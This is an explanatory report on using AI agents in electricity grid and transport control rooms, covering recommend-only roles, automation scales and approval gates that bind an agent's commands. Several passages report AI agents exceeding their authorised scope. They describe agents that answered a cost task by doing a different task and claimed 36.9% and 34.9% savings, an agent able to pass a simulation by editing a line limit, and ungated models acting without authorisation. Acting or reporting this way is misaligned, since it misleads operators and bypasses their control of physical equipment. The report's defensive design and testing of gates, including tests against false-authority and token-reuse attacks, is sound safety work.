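# AI agents in the operation of electricity grids and transport: recommend-only roles, approval and emergency authority

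## How electricity grids and transport networks are controlled

People run electricity grids, railways, road networks and airspace from control rooms. The operator is the person on shift with authority to run the system, such as a grid dispatcher, railway signaller, road traffic controller or air traffic controller. Operators watch measurements from equipment spread over hundreds of kilometres, decide what to change, and send commands to machines or instructions to other people. Companies that run these networks are beginning to add AI systems that analyse a situation and propose an action. The newest are AI agents, which pursue a task over several steps and can call software tools as well as answer questions. How much such a system may do alone depends on how the network is already controlled, and above all on how much time there is to decide.

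### The control cycle

Controlling an electricity grid or transport network involves repeating six steps: measure the system, estimate its present state, choose an action, authorise it, carry it out, and check the result. The check is also the first measurement of the next round.

Engineers build a smaller version of the cycle into machines. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, divides a control loop into a sensor, which measures a physical property; a controller, which compares the measurement with a target; and an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, which changes the physical process. A person authorises the loop's rule when configuring the controller, and the loop then runs without anyone approving each move. In a control room, a person usually carries out the authorising step, while the other steps differ across the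 three kinds of network.

| Step | Grid control room | Rail control centre | Air traffic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Devices in substations report power flows, voltages and breaker positions | Trackside equipment reports which sections hold a train and how signals and points stand | Radar and aircraft transmitters report position and height |
| Estimate the state | Software computes one consistent picture of the grid | Software shows trains against the timetable; the signaller looks for conflicts | Software merges reports into tracks; the controller projects them forward |
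| Choose | Dispatcher, with studies from support engineers | Signaller, with a network controller in wider disruption | Controller |
| Authorise | Dispatcher; for some actions also a supervisor or a neighbouring company | Signaller | Controller, by issuing a clearance |
| Carry out | Remote command to a breaker, or instruction to a power plant | Points and signals move; the driver drives | The pilot flies the clearance |
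| Check | New flows and alarms | Movement of the train | The pilot's readback, then the radar track |

For AI, the most important difference between these systems is how commands are carried out. An air traffic controller's instruction reaches the aircraft through a pilot, who repeats it back and can refuse it. A signaller's command passes through the interlocking, equipment that blocks any combination of signals and points that would put two trains on conflicting routes. A dispatcher can open a breaker in a distant substation with one command, and apart from some local blocking devices, there may be no second person or machine to stop it.

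*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes North American transmission operators who have passed a national examination, trained on their own network and been certified by fellow operators. These operators seek consensus on operating decisions. NIST gives air traffic control as an example of a system so complex that human operators must make sure each control action serves the system's larger objectives.

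### SCADA and state estimation

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, signals and valves. Unlike in office computing, a software error in OT can injure people or destroy machinery. The part of OT that operators use most is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which monitors and controls equipment remotely from a central place. A server in the control room polls field devices at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples), displays the readings, raises alarms and sends the operator's commands to the devices. Many field devices can also act on their own programming, without a command from the control centre.

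Rail systems use the same arrangement. In NIST's example, a rail control centre polls sections of line for the status of trains, signals and traction power. The software relays operators' commands but also issues its own, such as stopping a train before it enters a flooded or occupied section. Automatic action without approval has therefore been ordinary in these networks since long before anyone proposed using AI agents in them.

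Raw SCADA readings never agree exactly, because meters have errors and readings arrive seconds apart. Some lines also have no meter. If one meter shows 300 MW flowing into a substation and the meters on the outgoing lines add up to 290 MW, at least one reading is off. State estimation combines these imperfect measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. The software uses a network model, which is a computer model of how the lines connect and behave electrically, to find the voltages that best fit all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. From those voltages it computes the flow on every line, metered or not. This calculation produces most of what a dispatcher sees about the risk of overload and nearly everything an AI system would reason from.

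### Line limits and the N-1 rule

Current heats a power line, which makes the metal expand and the line sag. If the line sags far enough, the current jumps to a tree or the ground. Heating takes time, so a line can carry more current for ten minutes than it can all day, and its owner sets several limits for it. ISO New England (2025), which runs the high-voltage grid in the north-eastern United States, uses four: a normal limit for continuous use, a long-time emergency limit (12 hours in summer, 4 in winter), a short-time emergency limit of 15 minutes, and a "drastic action limit" of 5 minutes. The emergency limits allow for some wear on the equipment.

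Components can fail without notice, so grid companies follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid be able to lose any one of its N components in service without the others exceeding their limits. To test this, software takes the estimated state of the grid, removes one component at a time in simulation, and computes where the power would flow. North American rules require such an assessment at least once every 30 minutes.

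*System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification*, from the North American reliability body NERC, gives the example of a line that can carry 800 MVA continuously (megavolt-amperes, a unit close to megawatts), 900 MVA for four hours and 950 MVA for 15 minutes. The line is now carrying 500 MVA. If a simulation shows that losing another component would push the flow to 925 MVA, the operator may leave things as they are, provided there is a workable plan to bring the flow down within 15 minutes of the loss. If the simulated flow is 975 MVA, it exceeds even the 15-minute limit, and the operator has to act at once, although nothing has failed and the line is well below its continuous limit. Much of grid operation involves spending money and changing flows to prevent problems that have appeared only in simulations, so operators have to trust those simulations.

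After a component fails, operators repeat the test for the grid's new state. Under the EU regulation on grid operation, a grid is in an "alert state" if it is within its limits but lacks sufficient remedies for the loss of another component. It is in an "emergency state" if any limit has been breached.

The blackout of Italy on 28 September 2003 shows how much the rule can depend on people acting in time. UCTE, the association of continental European grid companies, reconstructed it in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 03:01 a Swiss line carrying power towards Italy failed after a flashover to a tree. Attempts to reconnect it failed because an automatic device blocked reconnection under the heavy load on the remaining lines. A second Swiss line took up much of the power, which overloaded it to a level it could bear for about 15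 minutes. At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre telephoned Rome and asked it to reduce Italian imports by 300 MW. Rome had done so by 03:21, but the reduction was too small. At 03:25 the second line, probably sagging from the heat, also flashed over to a tree. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected automatically about 12 seconds later, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after that.

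UCTE's investigators found that the grid complied with N-1 before the first failure. That finding relied on a remedy in another country, switching off pumps at Italian hydroelectric storage plants, which were drawing about 3,500 MW. The operators in Switzerland did not know that the overload was tolerable for only about 15 minutes, and only one operator was on shift. The measurements were good enough and an adequate action was available, but there were failures in choosing that action, getting another company to carry it out, and checking soon enough whether the smaller action taken instead had worked.

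### How much time there is

The fastest layer of grid control is the protection relay, a device that detects a fault and opens a breaker to isolate it. ISO New England expects automatic devices to finish within "cycles or seconds". A cycle of alternating current at 60 hertz lasts about 17 milliseconds. A relay and its breaker typically clear a fault on a major line in a few cycles, which is too fast for a person to be involved.

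All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, at a frequency of 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds generation, they slow down together and the frequency falls. Automatic controls on power plants raise output within seconds, and if that is not enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers. In Italy these measures briefly held the frequency near 49 hertz, but more power plants tripped and the grid collapsed at 47.5.

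Grid operators work to deadlines of minutes, set by the 5-minute and 15-minute limits on lines. NERC defines real-time operation as anything that must be done within an hour to keep the grid reliable. Operators follow a fairly fixed order of remedies. They first reroute power by switching, then move generation from one plant to another, and disconnect customers only when all other adjustments are exhausted. Planning happens in the hours and days before, when engineers forecast demand, schedule power plants, and decide which lines maintenance crews may take out of service.

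Transport has the same layers at a slower pace. On a railway with automatic train protection, onboard equipment takes seconds to brake a train that is about to pass a red signal, without involving the signaller. The signaller has minutes to hold or reroute trains, and planners settle timetables and track closures hours to months ahead. In the air, onboard collision-avoidance equipment instructs the pilots directly in the last tens of seconds before a possible collision. Air traffic controllers act a few minutes earlier. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles every minute, so a controller who notices the conflict when they are 30 nautical miles apart has two minutes before they meet. Flow managers limit departures hours earlier so that no controller has too many aircraft at once. On the roads, local control equipment changes traffic signals second by second,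 while staff in a traffic centre close lanes and set diversions over minutes.

The networks differ in what happens when nobody makes a decision. A railway can quickly reach a safe state, with every signal red and every train stopped. Passengers in a stopped train face delay and sometimes danger, but the trains do not collide. Aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a grid cannot pause while customers are drawing power. A grid dispatcher or air traffic controller who withholds a decision, or is slow to approve one, is therefore still making a choice with physical consequences.

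### Three kinds of AI

In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki (2025) traces decades of AI use in energy systems, from expert systems through machine learning to today's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Three kinds of system are now called AI, and they raise different questions about authority.

A forecasting model uses data to predict things like tomorrow's electricity demand, a wind farm's output an hour from now, or a train's delay. It doesn't propose actions, so its errors affect equipment through the people and scheduling software that rely on its predictions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid company ERCOT, describes purposes for machine learning that include better forecasts and real-time recommendations to operators.

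A trained control policy maps the state of the system directly to an action. Developers usually produce one by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator many thousands of times and training reinforces the actions that score well. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists a project of this type called HADREC, for emergency control of the grid in real time. Such a policy can respond in a fraction of a second, so it suits the layers of control where people are too slow. Engineers normally fix its set of actions in advance, so they can list everything it might do, but they can't always predict when it will take a given action.

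A language-model agent works from text and tools. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes its operation as a loop: the agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, issues a command or calls a tool, updates its memory and starts again until the task is done. This loop resembles the control cycle but has no authorisation step unless the designers add one. The paper also notes that errors can build up from one pass to the next and that some actions are irreversible.

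Language models are attractive for control rooms partly because operators have so many written procedures to search. Choi and colleagues counted 1,926 pages in the North American reliability standards, not including regional and company procedures, and an operator may need to find the right page within minutes. Their proposed assistant would search the procedures, suggest actions, test them on a network model and leave the decision to the operator. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists the obstacles: the grid obeys physical laws while the models' outputs are probabilistic, extreme events may be unlike anything in the training data, and confidentiality agreements keep developers from getting most grid data.

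### The overloaded line: an invented case

In this fictional case, two lines, A and B, carry power from the north of a region, where most of the power plants are, to the south, where most of the customers are. Weaker lines run alongside them. At 18:00 line A fails, and the flow on line B jumps to 540 MW, which is 108% of its continuous limit of 500 MW. The line's owner allows such an overload for 15 minutes, so the dispatcher has until 18:15 to reduce the flow by 40 MW.

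She can shift generation from northern to southern plants. According to the network model, 40% of any power shifted this way comes off line B, so she needs to shift 100 MW. The available southern plant can raise its output by 10 MW a minute, so the shift will take ten minutes. She must give the instruction by 18:05.

The operator can switch lines by opening one breaker, which would shift power onto the weaker lines within seconds. According to the network model, this would reduce the flow on line B to 480 MW, but that prediction holds only if the model has the correct position for every breaker. The switch would also leave one town dependent on a single line.

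She can instead disconnect customers. Cutting 100 MW of demand in the south, while northern plants reduce their output to match, relieves line B as much as the generation shift would. This takes about a minute but leaves tens of thousands of households without power.

Changing generation is the mildest remedy, but it is also the first to become unavailable. A dispatcher who spends six minutes studying a proposal can no longer solve the problem with generation alone, and by 18:13 only switching and disconnection remain. More work is needed after line B is back at 500 MW, because the grid has lost line A and may not survive another failure.

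Different kinds of AI could handle different parts of this case. A forecasting model could estimate whether demand in the south will fall by itself before 18:15. A control policy could select the breaker almost immediately. A language-model agent could read the alarms, look up the limit on line B, run all three remedies through the network model and write the dispatcher a proposal with reasons. If one of its tools can send commands to breakers, the agent could also do the switching.

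## What it means for an AI system only to recommend

An AI system has a recommend-only role if none of its outputs can change equipment unless an authorised person separately decides that it should. Whether a system has that role depends on its connections and permissions, whatever its supplier calls it. In the overloaded-line case, the dispatcher's screen might look much the same whether the language-model agent sent her a proposal or opened the breaker itself.

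### The test

An AI system's role in an installation is recommend-only if no equipment there can change state without a separate decision by an authorised person.

Whether an AI agent only recommends depends on what it can do, rather than what it usually does. Suppose an agent has a password for the switching software and instructions to wait for the dispatcher's consent. It may wait every time for a year, but a programming fault, a misread reply or text planted by an attacker could still make it open a breaker, so it is not recommend-only. An agent that can only read from SCADA does count as recommend-only, because no mistake in its output can open a breaker by itself.

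Equipment here includes the output settings of power plants as well as breakers, signals and points. Running a network model changes no equipment, so a recommend-only agent may run any number of simulations without approval. Messages are harder to classify. Staff at a power plant normally follow a dispatch instruction without reconsidering it, so an agent that sends such instructions in the dispatcher's name is changing equipment, even though the staff carry out the change.

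When an AI system only recommends, a person with authority over the equipment decides on each action after the system proposes it. An engineer who configures the software to accept every change below 50 MW is not making this kind of decision, because the engineer is approving a rule before any change has been proposed. The engineer who maintains the AI system also usually lacks authority over the equipment.

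Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with this role:

- **Acting after consent.** The AI system has a working route to the equipment and uses it once a person says yes.
- **Acting unless vetoed.** The system announces an action and carries it out if nobody objects in time.
- **Acting, then reporting.** The system acts first, and the person learns of it afterwards.

Consent is the closest to recommending but differs in what sends the command. The agent only recommends if the dispatcher enters the command in SCADA herself, or if separate software that the agent cannot alter holds the command until she releases it. If the agent itself waits for her approval and then sends the command, only its own behaviour prevents it from operating the breaker without approval.

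The veto differs from the other arrangements when a dispatcher is too busy to respond. Suppose she is on the telephone to a power plant from 18:02 to 18:06 and never looks at the proposal to open a breaker. With an agent that recommends or seeks consent, line B stays overloaded and nothing else changes. With a veto period of two minutes, her silence counts as approval, and the breaker opens while she is talking, leaving one town dependent on a single line.

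### Four scales of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published a ten-level scale of automation in a 1978 report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. Recommend-only systems are at levels 2 to 4, where the computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

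A single scale of automation mixes how much the computer narrows the choice with who makes the final decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function has its own scale from low to high. An alarm system, for example, can be highly automated in acquiring information but carry out no actions. The paper also argues that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

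The European aviation regulator, EASA, drew on these four functions for the AI levels in its guidance of March 2024. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval, and sorts AI systems by how much of it the human user keeps:

- **Level 1A** supports the user in acquiring and analysing information, and **level 1B** supports the user's decisions. The user has full authority.
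- **Level 2A** adds automatic action under the user's direction. The user can check every decision, intervene in every action and still has full authority.
- **Level 2B** systems take some decisions themselves under supervision, which leaves the user partial authority.
- **Level 3A** systems decide and act while a person can override them when an alert makes it necessary. At **level 3B** no person is involved.

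In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information but does not interact directly with users and has no link to decision-making. Detailed guidance for level 3 is still a draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August.

International standards define grades of automation for urban rail, from 0 to 4. At grade 0 the driver runs the train by sight, and at grade 1 the driver has backup from equipment that can brake the train. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab starts it and deals with faults. Grade 3 replaces the driver with an attendant elsewhere on the train, and grade 4 needs no staff on board.

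The agent in the overloaded-line case can rank differently on these scales, depending on how the company connects it. In each version below, the agent has read the alarms, tested the remedies in the network model and chosen the switching action.

| What happens next | Ten levels (1978) | Four functions (2000) | EASA level | Rail grade | Recommend-only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher opens the breaker in SCADA | 4 | Carrying out stays manual | 1B | None | Yes |
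| She clicks "approve" and the agent opens it | 5 | Carrying out is automatic | 2A | None | No |
| The agent opens it after two minutes unless she objects | 6 | Deciding and carrying out are automatic, with a veto | 2A or 2B | None | No |
| The agent opens it and then tells her | 7 | Deciding and carrying out are automatic | 2B or 3A | None | No |

EASA's level 2A can cover both the consent and the veto versions. Its examples include an assistant that configures the aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided, and an automatic landing that the pilot may abort. The two versions may be nearly equivalent for a pilot who watches the instruments throughout, but they are not for a dispatcher with other work, as the telephone call showed.

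EASA's overview states that the user carries out all actions at level 1, but a note to the detailed rules permits some automatic action at that level, which does not affect the classification. A company that buys a level 1 system may therefore still need to find out whether it can control equipment. When the level is in doubt, EASA tells applicants to assume the higher one, which would put the "approve" button in level 2A.

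The rail grades classify who runs the train, so they do not cover the agent. People in a control room can choose every diversion on a driverless metro at grade 4, and software could reroute trains without asking a signaller on a grade 1 railway, where every cab has a driver.

Rating a system on each of the four functions describes it most fully, but four separate ratings do not give a company the threshold it needs to set permissions. The test sets that threshold at the point where a command reaches equipment. It deliberately excludes how strongly the system influences the person, although most of the hard cases involve that influence.

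### Hard cases

**An alarm filter hides an alarm.** Kroposki describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, more than any dispatcher can read. Suppose an AI filter groups and ranks them, and drops the warning about line B. The filter has not changed any equipment, so it passes the test. *Automation* (2003), a human-factors standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out, and the filter still meets that definition. On EASA's scale it would be level 1A, which leaves full authority with the user, but a dispatcher cannot exercise that authority over a problem she doesn't know about.

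A recommend-only role prevents the AI system from taking a wrong action by itself, but it doesn't protect against a person failing to act because of what the system left out, which can be just as damaging on a grid. Under EASA's 2026 paper, a tool may need no qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is reliable enough, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unverified output in a safety-related activity, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This would apply to a tool that filters alarms, unless another person or program still checks the full list, because otherwise nobody verifies the alarms it removed.

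Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand for the next few minutes, and conventional dispatch software uses the forecast to calculate new output targets and automatically send them to power plants. If the forecast is 200 MW too high, the targets add up to 200 MW too much, and other controls have to correct the error. The model fails the test for a recommend-only role because its output changes what the plants do without anyone deciding on the particular change, even though the model never proposes an action.

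A person approved the dispatch software's rule, but the AI system's forecast now determines what that rule does, so the forecast is more than an input. EASA's scheme handles this case awkwardly because it classifies the system that contains the machine learning and excludes tasks that belong to conventional software. The forecast could therefore be classified as level 1A or even level 0. The practical remedy is to treat the forecast and the dispatch software as one chain and apply the test at the point where the targets are sent out.

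**A proposal is already loaded into the control screen.** The agent fills in the breaker's number and the command "open", and the dispatcher only has to press "execute". EASA classifies a similar case, in which a pilot confirms or amends a suggested radio frequency, as level 1B. The arrangement passes the test if her key press sends exactly the command she has read and does nothing else. It fails if the command goes out when a timer expires, or if the agent can change the breaker's number after she has read it. It also fails if the same key acknowledges alarms, because she might then open a breaker while trying to silence an alarm. Even when the arrangement passes, accepting the agent's choice is easier than refusing it, because accepting takes one key press and refusing means building another command by hand.

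**A short list omits the best option.** At 18:01 the agent offers the dispatcher switching or disconnection but leaves out shifting generation. She can choose freely between the two, and EASA explicitly still classifies a system that shows only some of the alternatives as level 1B. By 18:06, when she thinks of the southern power plant, it can no longer raise its output in time, so the agent's omission has ruled out the mildest remedy without the agent operating any equipment.

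In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked an agent to find the most critical single-line failures on a synthetic grid with 200 connection points, running it with four different language models. All four runs identified the same line as the one whose loss raised costs most, by 21.6%. Three also found a line whose loss left no feasible way to run the grid, but the fourth, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported no such case. A planner who had only the fourth run's list would have missed the most serious failure on the grid, and nothing in the list would have shown that it was incomplete.

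Information can also be left out before the language model sees anything. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), from the French grid company RTE, describes simulation results too large for a model to take in at once. The software therefore filters and condenses the results first, and the agent can request the details. If the agent doesn't, both it and anyone who trusts its summary are reasoning from the condensed version.

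Despite these cases, the test still works as a test of authority over equipment. A company that wants protection from bad advice also needs to check what the advice contains and leaves out.

### Systems in use and on trial

Grid companies have used forecasting models daily for years. The language-model systems that laboratories and companies described in 2025 and 2026 are mostly research projects or pilots, and they have narrower permissions than the phrase "AI in the control room" suggests.

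A US national laboratory, now named the National Laboratory of the Rockies, develops the control-room assistant eGridGPT. Choi and colleagues leave the final decision to a human operator because eGridGPT has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its suggestions automatically. The second reason places it in the recommend-only role. The preliminary case study was an office task, matching equipment names between operators' models and planners' models, so it gives little evidence about eGridGPT's advice during a disturbance.

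The laboratory's alarm tool, SEA-IT, runs on local computers and has US Department of Energy funding, according to Choi. Kroposki's slides show it explaining groups of alarms and displaying yes-or-no questions. One is whether to re-run a power-flow calculation, which affects nothing outside the computer. Others are whether to restart a communications link and whether to redispatch AGC, the automatic generation control that adjusts power plants to hold the frequency. The slides don't specify what happens after a "yes" to the AGC question. If it opens a form for the dispatcher to complete, the tool only recommends. If the tool then sends new targets to power plants, it acts after consent, at level 5 of the 1978 scale. The same slides list automation "especially in emergency condition" among the functions of future control rooms.

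PNNL is working with Amazon Web Services on tools for storms, wildfires and attacks on the grid. AZoM, a science news site, reports that the partners will test them in the laboratory's operations centre. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, partly to reduce the invented answers that language models produce. Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, says the aim is to sort data so that a person can make an informed decision. He adds that people cannot match the speed of data centres, whose demand can change within tens of milliseconds. An operator cannot act on advice that quickly, so tools that handled such swings directly would need authority to act without waiting for a person.

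California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a pilot in July 2025 of Genie, a generative AI product from the software company OATI. CAISO's engineers search hundreds of outage reports for keywords about planned maintenance, then load the relevant entries into grid software to calculate the effects. Genie will initially be used to scan the reports and write a summary, which does not involve controlling grid equipment. CAISO says it may consider automating more functions if the results are reliable.

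Grid-study agents have more freedom because they work on simulated networks. RTE's software gives an agent 34 tools for loading, changing and analysing a network model. Picault and Goubet call it a testbed, with several problems to solve before operational use. They want humans to explicitly validate critical actions, and they would not give users in grid operation the tools that alter the network's structure. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) presents a commercial system for deciding where new power plants and customers can connect. Its studies pause at decision points, and named people must sign off the decisions. In the company's own evaluation on 519 tasks, its system scored highest among those compared. Half of the score depended on records showing that the agent had run the right study on the right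 state of the grid, because an agent can also get a correct number from memory or by luck.

The agent that Konjicija and Peleš built shows why an agent should be free to choose its own changes only in a simulator. It edits a working copy of the grid data, runs a calculation and decides what to change next. They asked it to reduce generation costs by adjusting the output of power plants, on a grid where that output was already set at the lowest cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the agent correctly reported that it had not reduced the cost below $27,564. With GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it changed which plants were running, which was a different task, and reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9%.

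A validation program rejected commands that did not fit the network, but it let those changes through because switching a plant off was a valid command. The agent is also allowed to raise a line's limit, and the program checks for overloads against the limits in the edited copy. This is useful for studying a possible upgrade, but in the overloaded-line case, an agent with the same command could get a proposal through the simulation by changing line B's limit from 500 to 550 MW in the model. The real line would still be just as overloaded.

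Transport research follows the same pattern. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that began in 2023, brings together grid, railway and air traffic organisations to develop AI for their control rooms. Its researchers use simulators to compare AI that assists a person, AI that shares the work and AI that controls the network alone. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the air traffic company NATS, has built a computer model of British airspace in which AI agents direct simulated aircraft. It planned to follow this with shadow trials, in which agents receive live traffic data and choose clearances. No one transmits these clearances to pilots, so the agents have no authority over aircraft. Such trials can show how often the agents' choices differ from the controller's, but not how the controller would respond to their advice.

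### From advice to control in data-centre cooling

In an earlier case, Google moved an AI system at its data centres from recommending cooling settings to controlling them directly. In July 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at one data centre by up to 40%. The system used neural networks to predict how different settings of the pumps, chillers and cooling towers would affect energy use. It then recommended settings, and staff decided whether to apply them.

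The staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In August 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly, under staff supervision. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent the best combination to the data centre. A person approving each combination would have had to make 288 decisions a day. The companies reported average energy savings of around 30% after a few months.

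The AI system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, then checked the rest against safety constraints that the staff had written. The local control system checked the instructions again when they arrived. Engineers also confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment could use, which gave up some of the possible savings. The staff could end AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over.

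The work of carrying out frequent advice was enough to prompt this change, without any need to show that people made worse decisions than the AI. A dispatcher whose agent produces a proposal every few minutes would face the same burden. But a cooling system tolerates mistakes better than a grid does. Water and air warm up gradually, local controls can resume, and one company owns the equipment and bears most of the consequences. Opening a breaker moves power onto other lines within seconds, and some of those lines may belong to a neighbouring operator. The published savings compare cooling with and without AI, not the same system in its advisory and controlling roles, so they don't measure how much of the benefit came from removing the human decision.

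## What makes an approval binding

An approval is a person's decision to allow one specified action under stated conditions. It is binding if equipment cannot move without it, it releases only the action the person saw, and it lapses when the conditions change. A dispatcher can't tell just by looking at a dialog box with an "approve" button whether it meets any of these requirements.

### Telling an agent to ask first

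A company can write into an agent's instructions that it must request the dispatcher's approval before opening a breaker. The language model processes that instruction along with the rest of its input, such as alarms, procedures and its own earlier output. The agent will usually request approval, but nothing in the software guarantees that it will.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that both instructs the model and enforces approvals. Its "tool guides" add written guidance to the tool descriptions that the model reads. To enforce approvals, software scans the code that the agent has generated, pauses if it finds a call to a sensitive tool, and continues only after approval. The guidance influences what the model is likely to propose, but the software checks whatever it proposes. The system can also be set to grant approval automatically, so a company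 that relies on the pause must also control who can change the settings.

Other products let the agent judge when to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys current products and finds that Microsoft's Agent Framework can be set up so that the agent consults a person when its own confidence falls below a threshold. Under that rule, an agent that is confident but wrong about a breaker's position would not ask.

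Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and the Free Press Journal, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, report that AI agents exceeded their authorised scope on several occasions in 2026. In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) at China Southern Power Grid argue that even research agents, which do not operate the grid, must have limits built into the system and must pause for human approval at critical judgements.

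### From proposal to command

Suppose that at 18:01 the agent in the overloaded-line case proposes opening breaker 27, which would reduce the flow on line B from 540 to 480 MW. For the dispatcher's approval to be binding, the agent must have no password, key or network route to the switching software. It can only submit proposals to an action gate, separate software that holds the credentials, checks each proposed action and blocks those that fail. The agent must also be unable to edit the gate's rules or create approvals, because either ability would let it open the breaker without the dispatcher's approval.

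The agent submits a typed command, a fixed set of fields that each accept one kind of value. One field holds the action, "open", and another holds a breaker number from the company's register. The gate treats these fields as data. A request to open breaker 27 "and any others that seem necessary" does not fit the fields, so the gate rejects it.

The gate then compares the command with a permitted list and refuses anything that is not on it. An entry can restrict the type of action, its arguments and the number of uses. Changing such a list takes care. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a list that permits one deletion of item B and one deletion of item A, in that order. Each request uses up the first entry that fits. If someone widens the first entry to cover either item, a request to delete A uses it up, and a later, legitimate request to delete B fails. The list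 also now permits two deletions of A, which nobody intended.

If the command passes, the dispatcher sees the action, the agent's reason and the predicted effect, including the town that would depend on a single line. The gate should generate the description of the action from the command it is holding. If the agent wrote the description, the dispatcher could read "breaker 27" and release a command for breaker 72. The predicted flow should likewise come from the network model. The reason is still the agent's own text, and the dispatcher has to judge it.

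Her approval releases the command through a token, a code that the gate accepts only once. The gate ties the token to several details of the approval, and each tie prevents a different misuse.

| The gate ties the token to | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The user | Someone without authority over the breaker uses the dispatcher's approval |
| The session | An approval from this morning's disturbance releases a command tonight |
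| The tool | Approval to run a simulation releases a switching command |
| The exact arguments | Approval for breaker 27 releases a command for breaker 72 |
| A single use | "Raise output by 50 MW" runs twice and adds 100 MW |

Some products let the person edit a command while approving it. The token must then cover the edited command, and the network model must predict its effect again. Other products ask the person to approve the tool rather than the literal command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. In a control room, that could mean approving "switching" without approving a particular breaker.

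The dispatcher may also fail to answer. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security framework for agents, puts doubtful calls in a queue with a time limit. If the user rejects a call or the time runs out, the software blocks it and records the event. The breaker would therefore stay closed during the four minutes the dispatcher spends on the telephone.

Finally, the gate sends the command once and records the outcome. A failed attempt should still use up the approval, as it does under Agenra's rule. A breaker may have opened even though its confirmation was lost, so the dispatcher needs to check its position before approving another attempt. The log should be outside the agent's control and include refused, expired and completed actions. Meng and colleagues want records to identify who authorised each step and which assumptions people rejected, because responsibility is otherwise unclear.

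An agent behind such a gate still has a recommend-only role, even if the dispatcher never types a command into SCADA.

### An experiment on a model of the Greek grid

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a gate of this kind and tested whether it held. Their agent answered operators' questions using a network model of the Greek transmission grid with 46 lines, supplied with historical measurements. It could propose calls to nine tools. The surrounding software enforced four rules:

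- Only tools on the permitted list could run.
- No run could exceed its limit on steps, normally five.
- No action with side effects could run without the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results had to come from the calculation software or from the checked arguments of a call.

Three of the tools required approval. One simulated the loss of a line, and the other two started forecasts. When the model proposed one of these calls, the software created a token tied to the user, session, tool and arguments. The call ran when the operator approved it, and the token expired after 300 seconds by default. Approval required a separate action on the dashboard, so a message in the conversation claiming approval had no effect.

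The researchers wrote 118 tasks, which included ordinary questions, malformed requests, missing data and failed services. Twelve tasks tested approval directly, and another 14 were attacks, such as claiming false authority or reusing an old token. The main language model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, attempted the full set five times, for 590 runs. In a separate study, four models each attempted it three times, for 1,416 runs. All four were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers checked the rules against the stored log, not the models' accounts of what they had done.

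They found no breach of any rule in either set of runs. During the 590 runs, the main model proposed a tool outside the permitted list 15 times, and the software blocked every attempt. The software also refused every reused token. The models still made mistakes that broke no rules. The main model completed 93.7% of its runs successfully, and its errors included choosing the wrong data series or the wrong hour.

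The researchers then removed the governance layer and left the main model with the same tools. In all 45 runs that required approval, the model executed the action without authorisation, and only 39.2% of the answers had numbers that the calculations supported. Disabling only the approval gate also let all 45 actions through. These tasks asked for the gated action, so the model was mostly following the request. The experiment compared a gate with no gate, and doesn't measure how often a model would disobey an instruction to wait.

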